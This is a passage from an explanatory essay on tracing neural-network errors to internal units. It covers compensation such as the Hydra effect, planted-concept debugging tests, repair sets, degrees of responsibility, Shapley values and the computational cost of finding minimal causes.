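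All these tests become harder to interpret when later units respond to the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a seven-billion-parameter language model, using prompts about facts such as which sport a person played. They measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's answer and by how much that logit dropped when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

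The researchers expected the second measure to be at least as large as the first, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In most layers it was smaller. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 caused the heads in layer 20 to contribute more than before, which made up for part of the lost contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some later layers that normally lower the answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation. The compensation was only partial, and individual replacements gave such variable results that the researchers averaged over 15 prompts.

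Compensation can hide the cause of an error. Suppose the margin in favor of the wrong class is 1.0. An early unit directly contributes 1.6 to it, and a later unit that responds to the early one contributes −0.9. Ablating the early unit removes both contributions, so the margin falls to 0.3 and the error remains. If a researcher holds the later unit at −0.9 during the ablation, the margin becomes −0.6 and the error disappears. The early unit's direct contribution was therefore large enough to decide the answer, but the network would still have made the error without it if the later unit had been free to respond. Gong and colleagues used the same kind of control when they froze the backup heads at their original outputs. The correct name's lead then fell sharply, which confirmed that those heads had been compensating.

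The name "Hydra effect" suggests that units switch on when others fail. Ahmad and colleagues tested this against their view that compensating units were already at work, by changing a neuron in steps instead of simply removing it. They gave four language models statements to judge true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one fact and had the opposite answer, and they kept only the pairs that a model judged correctly. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on the statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

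$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

The dose is $\lambda$. At 1 the neuron keeps its original activation, at 0 it carries no information about which statement it received, and at −1 it has the partner's activation.

On this scale, setting a neuron to zero often doesn't remove its signal. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, twice as far from neutral as the partner's value. For the false statement, zero is a dose of 2, which exaggerates the signal. In both cases, the ablation pushes the neuron past its value for "false". The average activation is close to neutral over the whole dataset, but it can be a large dose for a pair whose two activations are close together. With resampling, the dose depends on which other input supplies the value.

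Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later directions, which are neurons or fixed combinations of them, contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. They modelled the contribution as a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is what direction *r* contributes when the dosed neuron is neutral, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the dose. For 68 of the 81, the slope was reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, so they worked against the neuron's signal and their opposition faded as the signal did. The researchers call them counterweights. The other 16 passed the signal on. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at doses of one half and minus one half with a median error of 9% of the range.

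A unit that switched on only after a failure should stay flat and then rise, so this is good evidence that these directions don't work that way. The researchers chose directions whose weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the 68 of 81 is not an estimate for units in general. They also applied the method to the naming task in GPT-2-small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all as counterweights. Dormant backups of the kind Gong and colleagues describe could still exist, but these results make them look less common.

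In models with hundreds of thousands of neurons, changing one or two to their partners' values removed more than half of the correct verdicts' average lead. Changing one neuron removed 52.7% in Llama-3-8B, and changing two together removed between 53.9% and 56.6% in the other three models. The correct verdict was still ahead on average in all four models, so a neuron can account for half of an effect without deciding the answer. In Llama, the correct verdict's lead over the wrong one, added up over the true and false statements, fell from 7.78 to 3.67. The experiment covered only correct answers, so it doesn't show that errors are equally concentrated.

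For a unit far from the output, varying the activation gradually and plotting the margin would be better than relying on one ablation. If the answer becomes correct while the activation is within its normal range, the evidence that the unit caused the error is fairly strong. If it becomes correct only outside that range, the correction depends on a state that the network may never enter by itself. For a unit that feeds a linear decision layer, the plot is always a straight line, so two points are enough.

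### Errors with a planted cause

A method for finding causes is easier to judge when the researchers already know the cause. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) trained 20 versions of a five-animal classifier, planting one misleading association in each version's training data as a known cause of errors. In one version, every training photograph of a dog contained snow. That network recognised 76% of dogs in snow but only 12% of dogs without it.

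To explain an error, their method uses a bank of 168 concepts, including objects, textures and image qualities such as blur. For each concept, they collected 100 images with it and 100 without it, then found the direction that best separates the two groups in the network's last layer before the decision layer. The method then looks for a mixture of concepts that would correct the error when added to or subtracted from the image's activations. A penalty keeps the mixture small, and limits stop the method from adding a concept already present or removing one that is absent.

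For each version, the researchers explained 50 errors on images without the planted concept, one error at a time. The planted concept was among the top three in 95% of cases on average. On the same images, the rate was 4% for a network trained without the planted associations and 2% for three concepts chosen at random. The control network's low rate shows that the method doesn't list snow for every image of a dog on grass. The control was less reassuring in two versions, where the planted concept was in the top three for 66% (birds and water) and 50% (dogs and horses) of its explanations.

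A simpler version of the method added one concept at a time and ranked the concepts by how much each raised the probability of the true class. The planted concept ranked in the top three in 91% of cases, so adding one concept was usually enough to identify the problem, although raising that probability doesn't necessarily correct the answer. Each concept is a direction that can involve all the neurons in the layer, so this experiment can support a claim about one concept but not about one neuron.

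Finding what a network learned is also different from finding what caused a particular error. In the version with elephants and buildings, the network misclassified 28% of elephants without buildings and 18% of elephants with them. If the two groups of photographs were otherwise similar, only about a third of the errors in the first group were due to the missing building. Yet the method put "building" in its top three for every error it examined. Adding a building might have corrected many of these errors, but that doesn't mean the missing building caused all of them.

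Abid and colleagues also tested their method without the planted concept in the concept bank. In the test with dogs and snow, the highest-ranked concepts became "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight". "Mountain" is a reasonable hint, but someone who didn't know about the snow could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Several related concepts near the top of a list may mean that the cause is distributed, or that a single cause is missing from the list.

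### Does a repair also correct similar errors?

If two errors have the same cause, repairing one should help with the other. *Where do Models go Wrong?* tests this by comparing filters' saliency across images. Two misclassified images are neighbours if the same filters are unusually salient for both. Neighbours often involve the same pair of classes, such as beagles and basset hounds in photographs where their legs are hard to see.

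The researchers adjusted the network's most salient filters by a single training step on one misclassified image, then checked the image's ten nearest neighbours in a separate set of misclassified photographs. They repeated this for over 10,000 images, starting from the original network each time. Adjusting the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected the chosen image as often as adjusting the entire network. It also corrected more of the neighbours than adjusting the same number of random or least salient filters.

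This is useful evidence that related errors depend on some of the same filters, but weak evidence for single causes. The researchers tried groups of 1, 5, 25, 75, 150 and 300 filters, and it took 150 to match the full network. But 150 isn't the number of causes behind an error, because the training step changed all the chosen filters at once, and many of those changes may have been unnecessary. To find out, someone would have to undo the changes one by one and see which were needed for the correction.

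The transfer to neighbours may also have a simpler explanation. A training step on a beagle that the network called a basset hound makes the network more likely to answer "beagle". This would correct other beagles with the same wrong answer even if the step repaired no specific fault. The neighbours were all already misclassified, so testing them can't detect new errors caused by such a shift. Counting how many correctly classified basset hounds became "beagles" would help to distinguish a repaired fault from a general shift towards one class.

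### Is the fault in the features or in the decision layer?

A researcher can narrow down where an error arose without identifying a specific unit. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used CLIP as a reference for a ResNet-18 with ten classes. They fitted a linear map from the ResNet's features to CLIP's, then used CLIP to classify the mapped features. If CLIP classifies them correctly, the ResNet's features were probably good enough and the fault lies in its decision layer. If CLIP misclassifies them, the fault probably lies in the ResNet's feature extractor.

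The ResNet misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of these correctly when given the images directly. The method attributed 61 of the 145 errors to the feature extractor and 84 to the decision layer. For one photograph of a ship, CLIP classified the ResNet's translated features as "frog", so the method attributed the error to the extractor. For another, CLIP classified the translated features as "ship" although the ResNet had classified the image as "dog", so the method attributed the error to the decision layer. When both parts are faulty, the method attributes the error only to the extractor.

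To check the method, Hu and colleagues damaged the network deliberately by randomising some of its weights.

| Where they damaged the network | Errors attributed to the extractor | Errors attributed to the decision layer |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout the extractor | 4,271 | 405 |
| Decision layer | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block of layers in the extractor | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The first two results are convincing, but in the third the method attributed most errors to the wrong part, possibly because the map and CLIP's classifier together act as a second decision layer, which may cope with damaged features better than the original one. If so, a "decision-layer fault" means only that some other decision layer could have classified the same features correctly. The figure of 84 may therefore be too high.

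The division between decision-layer and extractor faults helps in choosing the next test. The maracas error was a decision-layer fault, and subtracting each unit's contribution gives exact answers for such errors. A table detector that responds to the ground is an extractor fault, and tracing it further back means dealing with compensation. The division does not show how many units were involved in either case, because a decision-layer fault can come from one large weight or from hundreds of small ones.

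Finding the right answer somewhere inside a network doesn't prove that the network used it. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) examined three models that answer yes-or-no questions about pictures. In 68% to 91% of their errors, the correct answer was the leading candidate in at least one middle layer. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since there were only two likely answers and 12 to 21 layers to search. Zhang also replaced the middle-layer activations with those from questions the model had answered correctly. At each layer and position, this corrected at most one error in about 50 attempts per model.

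Zhang takes this as evidence that the answer in the middle layers did not affect the final one. But to avoid copying in the right answer, Zhang took replacement activations only from questions with the opposite answer. If the model had wrongly said "no", the replacements came from a question to which "no" was correct, so they would be expected to support the same mistake. Questions with more than two possible answers would allow a fairer test, because the replacements could come from a question whose answer was neither the right one nor the model's wrong one.

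## What happens when several weak units cause an error together?

Sometimes no single unit or pair of units behind an error is strong enough to decide it. Image D, an invented example, has six units, two competing classes and the same margin of 1.00 as images A to C. The units' contribution differences are 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and −1.00.

| Units switched off | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
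| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 and 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 | −0.35 |
| 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 | −0.05 |

For Image D, switching off the two strongest units leaves the wrong class ahead by 0.05, so no pair can correct the error. Switching off the three weakest of the five positive units puts the true class ahead by 0.05, so any three of the five can correct it. A repair set is a group of units that corrects an error when switched off together, when no smaller part of the group is enough. Image D has ten repair sets, one for each choice of three units from the five. The sixth unit belongs to none of them because it favours the true class.

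In this case, ablating any one or two units does not correct the error. Ablating the three strongest units does, but reporting those three as the cause would be misleading, because ablating the three weakest also corrects the error, and that set includes neither of the two strongest.

### Finding a smallest repair set

With two classes, sorting is enough. Rank the units by contribution difference and switch them off from the top down until

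$$d_{(1)} + d_{(2)} + \dots + d_{(k)} > m$$

where $d_{(1)}$ is the largest difference, $d_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on. The first *k* that satisfies this is the size of the smallest repair set. No group of *k* − 1 units has a larger total than the top *k* − 1, so if those fail, every group of that size fails. Sorting *n* units takes time proportional to *n* log *n*, which is negligible for a layer of 2,048. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) uses the same argument for a closely related problem, finding the fewest features that guarantee a linear classifier's answer. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) extends the proof to linear classifiers that can decline to answer.

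A single error can have a very large number of repair sets. Suppose 21 units contribute 0.10 each and one contributes −1.10, which again gives a margin of 1.00. Correcting the error requires removing eleven of the 21 units, and there are 352,716 ways to choose them. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* describes a way to produce such sets one after another with only a short wait between them, but the full list would still be too long for anyone to read.

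Sorting also stops working when more classes are in contention. Removing the chosen units must then put the true class ahead of every rival, and the units rank differently for each rival. Suppose six rivals each lead the true class by 0.5, and three units each add 1 to the logits of some rivals and nothing to the true class.

| Unit | Rivals it supports |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Q | 1, 3, 5 |
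| R | 2, 4, 6 |

Switching off Q and R corrects the error, because every rival loses at least 1. Someone who starts with P, which supports the most rivals, still has to switch off both Q and R. Finding the fewest units that together support every rival is the set cover problem, and no known method solves every case of it quickly.

A computer can find a small repair set by trying every combination of features. With 78 candidate features, roughly the number that matter for two classes in Wong and colleagues' sparse layer, there are 76,076 groups of three but about 1.3 trillion groups of ten. The search therefore becomes impractical when the evidence is spread across many features.

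Deeper networks are harder even with two classes. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) studies the smallest number of input features that must change to alter a model's answer. Finding this number is quick for a single linear layer and for a family of branching diagrams that includes decision trees. For networks with several layers, the problem is NP-complete, like set cover. These results describe the worst case, and many individual errors may be easier.

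### How responsible is each unit?

No unit in image D passes the counterfactual test, yet it would be odd to conclude that none of them caused the error. The same problem arises when Mr B wins an election against Mr G by 11 votes to 0. No single vote was decisive, so no vote counts as a cause of the victory under a simple counterfactual test.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with this in their account of actual causes by testing each vote under changed circumstances, which they call a contingency. If five of the eleven voters had switched to Mr G, Mr B would still have won by 6–5, and each of his remaining votes would have been decisive. Each of the eleven votes therefore counts as a cause.

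Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the number of changes into a measure. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the cause becomes decisive. At 6–5, *k* is 0 and each majority voter has a responsibility of 1. At 11–0, *k* is 5 and each has 1/6. Anyone who voted for the loser has a responsibility of 0.

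For image D, the changes are ablations. Switching off any two of the five positive units leaves the wrong class ahead, but switching off a third unit corrects the error. Each of the five therefore has *k* = 2 and a responsibility of 1/3, although the strongest contributes far more than the weakest. A unit has a responsibility of 1 exactly when ablating it alone corrects the error, so the measure extends the single-unit test to errors that test would miss.

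Equal responsibilities can also come from different situations. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) considers a system that must eventually grant every request, and a run in which three grants follow one request. The run breaks this rule only if all three grants are deleted, so each grant has a responsibility of 1/3, like the units in image D. But image D has ten repair sets, whereas this run has only one set of deletions that breaks the rule.

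The measure does distinguish causes that were needed together from causes that could replace each other. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives an example in which lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match. Each has a responsibility of 1 if the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, and 1/2 if either would have been enough. Without the measure, Halpern and Pearl's account counts the lightning and the match as causes in both cases.

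Halpern stresses that the result depends on which variables people choose to describe the situation. In a network, it depends on what the researcher counts as a unit. Suppose a researcher treats the 0.50 and 0.45 units in image D as one learned feature that contributes 0.95. Switching off both this feature and any one of the other three units corrects the error, so the responsibility of all four rises to 1/2, even though the network has not changed. Responsibilities are therefore hard to compare between networks, or between neurons and learned features in the same network.

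Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, object that researchers have developed definitions of this kind by revising them after each new counterexample. They add that most of the tests involve variables with only two values, so there is less evidence that the definitions work for other variables. Unit activations can take many values, but the responsibilities for image D assume that each unit is either at its original activation or off. Albantakis and colleagues propose an alternative that considers all possible states of a system at once and assigns a strength to causes made up of several elements. For a linear decision layer, responsibility is simpler and easier to check by hand, as long as the replacement value is stated.

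### Other ways to divide an error among units

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed another way of sharing credit in 1953, for dividing a group's winnings among its members. To apply it to an error, let $v(S)$ be 1 if switching off the units in *S* corrects the error and 0 if it doesn't. The Shapley value of unit *i* among *n* units is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

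where *N* is the set of all *n* units. This equals the average effect of switching off unit *i* when someone switches the units off in a random order. In image D, with the sixth unit held fixed, the answer always changes at the third removal. Each of the five units is third in one-fifth of all orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/5.

| Measure | What it measures | 0.50 unit | 0.30 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
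| Single ablation | Whether removing the unit alone corrects the error | No | No |
| Contribution difference | How far the unit pushes the margin towards the wrong class | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Degree of responsibility | How few other ablations make the unit decisive | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value for the flip | How often the unit's removal tips the answer in a random order | 1/5 | 1/5 |

These Shapley values depend on holding the sixth unit fixed. If it is also removed in random order, its removal can turn a corrected answer back into an error. Its Shapley value is then −1/2, and the other five drop to 1/10 each. All these values are for the flip. For the margin, a unit's Shapley value in a linear layer is its contribution difference, because removing it has the same effect whichever units are already off.

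Image D's five units have equal responsibility and equal Shapley values, but units with equal responsibility can have different Shapley values. Suppose the contribution differences are 0.90, 0.40, 0.35, 0.35 and −1.00. The 0.90 unit and any other positive unit together correct the error, as do the three weaker positive units. All four positive units therefore have a responsibility of 1/2. With the last unit held fixed, the Shapley value is 1/2 for the strongest unit and 1/6 for each of the other three, so Shapley values better reflect how unequal the units are. The contribution difference is usually enough for deciding which unit to inspect first, and in a linear layer it also takes the least computation.

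### Sets that change an answer and sets that guarantee it

Researchers who want provable explanations define two kinds of minimal set. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, state both in general terms. One is the contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features whose change can alter the answer. The other is the abductive explanation, a minimal set of features that guarantees the answer if they stay the same, whatever happens to everything else. If $v$ is the actual input and the classifier $\kappa$ gives it the answer *c*, the sets *Y* (contrastive) and *X* (abductive) satisfy

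$$\exists x:\; x_j = v_j \text{ for all } j \notin Y,\; \kappa(x) \neq c$$

$$\forall x:\; \text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X, \text{ then } \kappa(x) = c$$

If the features are on/off units and there are two classes, a repair set is a contrastive explanation of the error. An abductive explanation is a set of active units that keeps the answer wrong even if the other units are off. In image D, the abductive explanations are also the ten groups of three, because any three positive units add up to at least 1.05 and the opposing evidence is 1.00.

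The two kinds of set usually differ. If a forest fire needed both lightning and a match, removing either one would have prevented it, so each is a contrastive explanation, and the only abductive explanation contains both. If either alone was enough to start the fire, each is an abductive explanation, and the only contrastive explanation contains both. In general, every abductive explanation shares at least one member with every contrastive explanation, so a complete list of one kind determines the complete list of the other.

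Cuartas Granada and colleagues also score each feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it. Each positive unit in image D appears in six of the ten explanations, so its score is 0.6. The researchers call this score unbiased, but it is one more way of dividing credit among the units, and it does not account for how strong they are.

Finite automata are simple machines that read a word one letter at a time. One such automaton, given the word "bbbbb", reaches an accepting state after two letters, but it accepts any five-letter word whose third letter is "b". The path through a readable machine is therefore not always the shortest reason for its answer. The same applies to decision trees, where the path lists every test the tree made, including any that could have gone the other way without changing the class.

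Finding the smallest set that guarantees an answer, called a sufficient set, can be harder than finding the smallest set that changes it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* shows that the smallest sufficient set remains easy to find for a single linear layer, but that the problem is NP-complete for the branching diagrams and harder still for networks with several layers. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) shows that the problem is NP-complete for multilayer networks even when all other features are set to one fixed baseline value, which is the version closest to ablation. The paper instead proposes training networks to produce a short sufficient set along with each answer. This avoids a long search, but the resulting set is not necessarily the smallest.

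### What it costs to find every cause

The most complete calculation so far is in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, August 2026), which presents a method proven to find every minimal actual cause of a network's prediction. The method uses Halpern's 2015 revision of the definition, in which a contingency may only hold other variables at their actual values. Under this version, image D has ten causes of three units each, so a single unit is only part of a cause. Holding later units at their original values to rule out compensation is a contingency of the same kind.

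The method works on yes-or-no input features that can influence one another. In one example, a network rates a loan applicant as high risk. High expenses are a cause, because without them the rating would fall. Negative cashflow is also a cause, but only if the applicant's unsecured exposure is held at its actual value, since a change in cashflow would otherwise change the exposure too.

Testing every combination would take too long, so the program calculates limits on the network's output for whole groups of combinations. It discards a group if the limits rule out any change in the prediction, and splits the group if they are inconclusive. With a budget of 180 seconds per prediction, it finished every test with up to 28 variables, and the median time at 28 was 34.5 seconds. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables, and all of them did at 34. Trying every combination, even with some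 shortcuts, failed from 22 variables onwards.

In the worst case, the work grows as $3^n$ for *n* variables, because the program may have to consider changing each variable, holding it fixed or leaving it free. Network size mattered much less. With ten variables, going from 96 to 8,160 hidden units hardly affected the running time.

Most of the 115 completed runs (68.7%) had more than one minimal cause, while 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none. Limiting the search to causes with at most eight variables would have missed about 41% of the causes. The networks and the links between variables were artificial, so these percentages are not estimates for image classifiers. They do show that an exact method can return far more causes than a person wants to read. In a case study of a network that flags American food-assistance households for review, the median household had 23 causes.

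The variables in this search are inputs, but in principle it could instead treat each hidden unit as a variable that is on or off. However, QPM's 50 features already exceed the sizes at which every run finished, and an ordinary layer of 2,048 units far exceeds them. For errors between two classes in a linear layer, sorting is enough to find one smallest set.

### When contributions do not add up

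In earlier layers, the effect of removing a unit can depend on which other units are active. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, is enough to combine two units, each 0 or 1, according to a logical rule.

| Combination | Formula | Both on | One on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adder | $x + y$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

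If an AND of two units causes an error, switching off either one corrects it, and the two separate effects add up to twice the effect of switching off both. If an OR causes the error, switching off only one unit has no effect. Rejecting a Sudoku board works like an OR, since one false alarm is enough.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses this OR formula to test programs that search a network for the parts behind a behaviour. The three methods it studies do not identify both inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains why. Disrupting parts of a working network can reveal all the inputs of an AND but not of an OR, while the reverse is true of restoring parts of a disrupted network. Either method can reveal all the inputs of an adder. Someone investigating an error should therefore do both, switching units off for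 the misclassified image and copying their original activations into the network's run on a correctly classified one. If either of two units can create the error by itself in the correctly classified image, each can probably sustain it in the misclassified image when the other is off.

Units can also combine to produce a concept that none of them represents alone. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) builds a graph of the concepts in each layer of a ResNet-50 and estimates how strongly each concept contributes to those in later layers. The paper applies this method to a photograph of a border collie, altered slightly to make the network classify it as a sea slug. In the earlier layers, the graph shows a wrinkle-like shape, a black and white rounded ear and white fur. None of these concepts is wrong in itself, but together they produce a "sea-slug wrinkle" concept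 in a later layer, which contributes to the misclassification.

A researcher who looked only at the later layer might blame that one concept, and ablating it might correct the error, but one layer earlier the cause appears to be spread across several concepts. The reverse happened with the Sudoku boards, where several wrong concepts came from one misread digit. Whether an error has a single cause can thus depend on the layer examined. The sea-slug case only illustrates this, because Kim and colleagues do not remove the earlier concepts to see whether the answer changes, and an image altered to cause an error may not resemble natural mistakes. They also trace a natural error, where the network mistook a tiger cat for a boxer dog. Boxer features in the upper part of the picture competed with cat features in the lower part, but here too the graph only suggests a cause.

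### An error that takes eight changes to repair

A language-model error shows how far single-unit tests can fall short. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied a version of Llama 3.1 that wrongly judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.8 in a question-and-answer format but answered correctly in a simpler format. At layer 10, 16 of the 20 learned features that Sandoval compared were active in both cases. The cases differed partly in how strongly features were active. In a later layer, for example, a feature that detects the format was about 1.5 times as active in the failing case as in the correct one (15.1 versus 9.8).

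Sandoval then copied attention activity at layer 10 from the correct run into the failing one. Changing a single attention head never repaired the answer. Changing any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads always repaired it, but seven were never enough. The error has the same structure as the one on image D, with 12,870 smallest groups instead of ten. If the result is right, each of the 16 heads has a responsibility of 1/8.

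The result needs replication. It concerns one model, and only two of the five number pairs produced the error. The method repaired the error for 9.8 and 9.11 but not for 10.9 and 10.11. Sandoval reports 1,000 successful trials, but the model ran without randomness on the same question, so the trials are close to one observation repeated. The clean split between even and odd heads is also surprising, because their numbering has no obvious meaning. Sandoval did not change the amplified features one at a time, so the comparison shows that these features differ between the formats but not that the difference caused the error.

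### From neurons to groups

If several neurons represent one concept and each also responds to other things, it may make sense to treat the group as the unit. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) does this automatically. It describes a neuron by the 50 image patches that activate it most, then finds a small set of neurons in the preceding layer, usually 16, whose removal would change that set of patches the most. Finally, it groups neurons that respond to similar patches. A polysemantic neuron can belong to several groups.

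One way to judge whether an image contains a group's concept is to take the geometric mean of the neurons' activations, each divided by that neuron's highest value. Two neurons at 0.9 give a score of 0.9, but one at 0.9 and one at 0.01 give about 0.09. A single neuron that responds for some other reason therefore cannot produce a high score by itself.

Cao and colleagues used the method on photographs that a ResNet-50 had wrongly classified as "bee". Most of these photographs scored highly for two groups of neurons, one that responds to pink petals and one that responds to green backgrounds. When the researchers switched off all the neurons in both groups, the network no longer answered "bee", while switching off random neurons hardly changed the probabilities. This is reasonable evidence that the network mistakes flowers and leaves for signs of a bee, but weaker evidence about repair sets,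 because the new answer may also have been wrong and some neurons in each group may not have needed to be switched off.

Their experiments also suggest that single-neuron scores become less reliable when added up over larger groups. The correlation between a single neuron's score and the effect of removing that neuron was above 0.6 in every layer and nearly 1 in some. When they removed random groups of neurons and added up the scores, the correlation fell as the groups grew. We would expect this if neurons duplicate one another or matter only in combination, but adding up the scores' absolute values could also contribute.

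### Is a short list good enough?

An explanation that names several units can arguably still be useful. A QPM uses five features per class, and a person can read five names as easily as one. Chockler similarly argues that calculating every degree of responsibility is impractical for large systems, but finding only the causes above some threshold is manageable. An IBM program for checking hardware designs marks the approximate causes of a failure with red dots on a timing diagram, and engineers use it extensively. Chockler also cites evidence that degrees of responsibility roughly match how people assign responsibility.

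This is a good reply when a few units account for the error, but a threshold works less well for weak causes. A threshold of 1/2 would return no units for image D. In the example with 21 equal units, each has a responsibility of only 1/11, so a threshold low enough to include any of them returns all 21, and the list is no longer short.

A list of units can also leave out how they combine. "The 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 units" is a repair set for image D, but a reader would probably assume that all three were needed and that the other two positive units were harmless. If the network were then retrained to rely less on those three, the other two could still contribute to later errors. "Any three of these five" is just as easy to understand and describes all ten repair sets. For an AND or an OR, the list should likewise show whether the units were needed together or could replace one another. User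 studies would have to test how much this helps people predict or repair a network's errors, since the size of a set does not show that anyone understands it.
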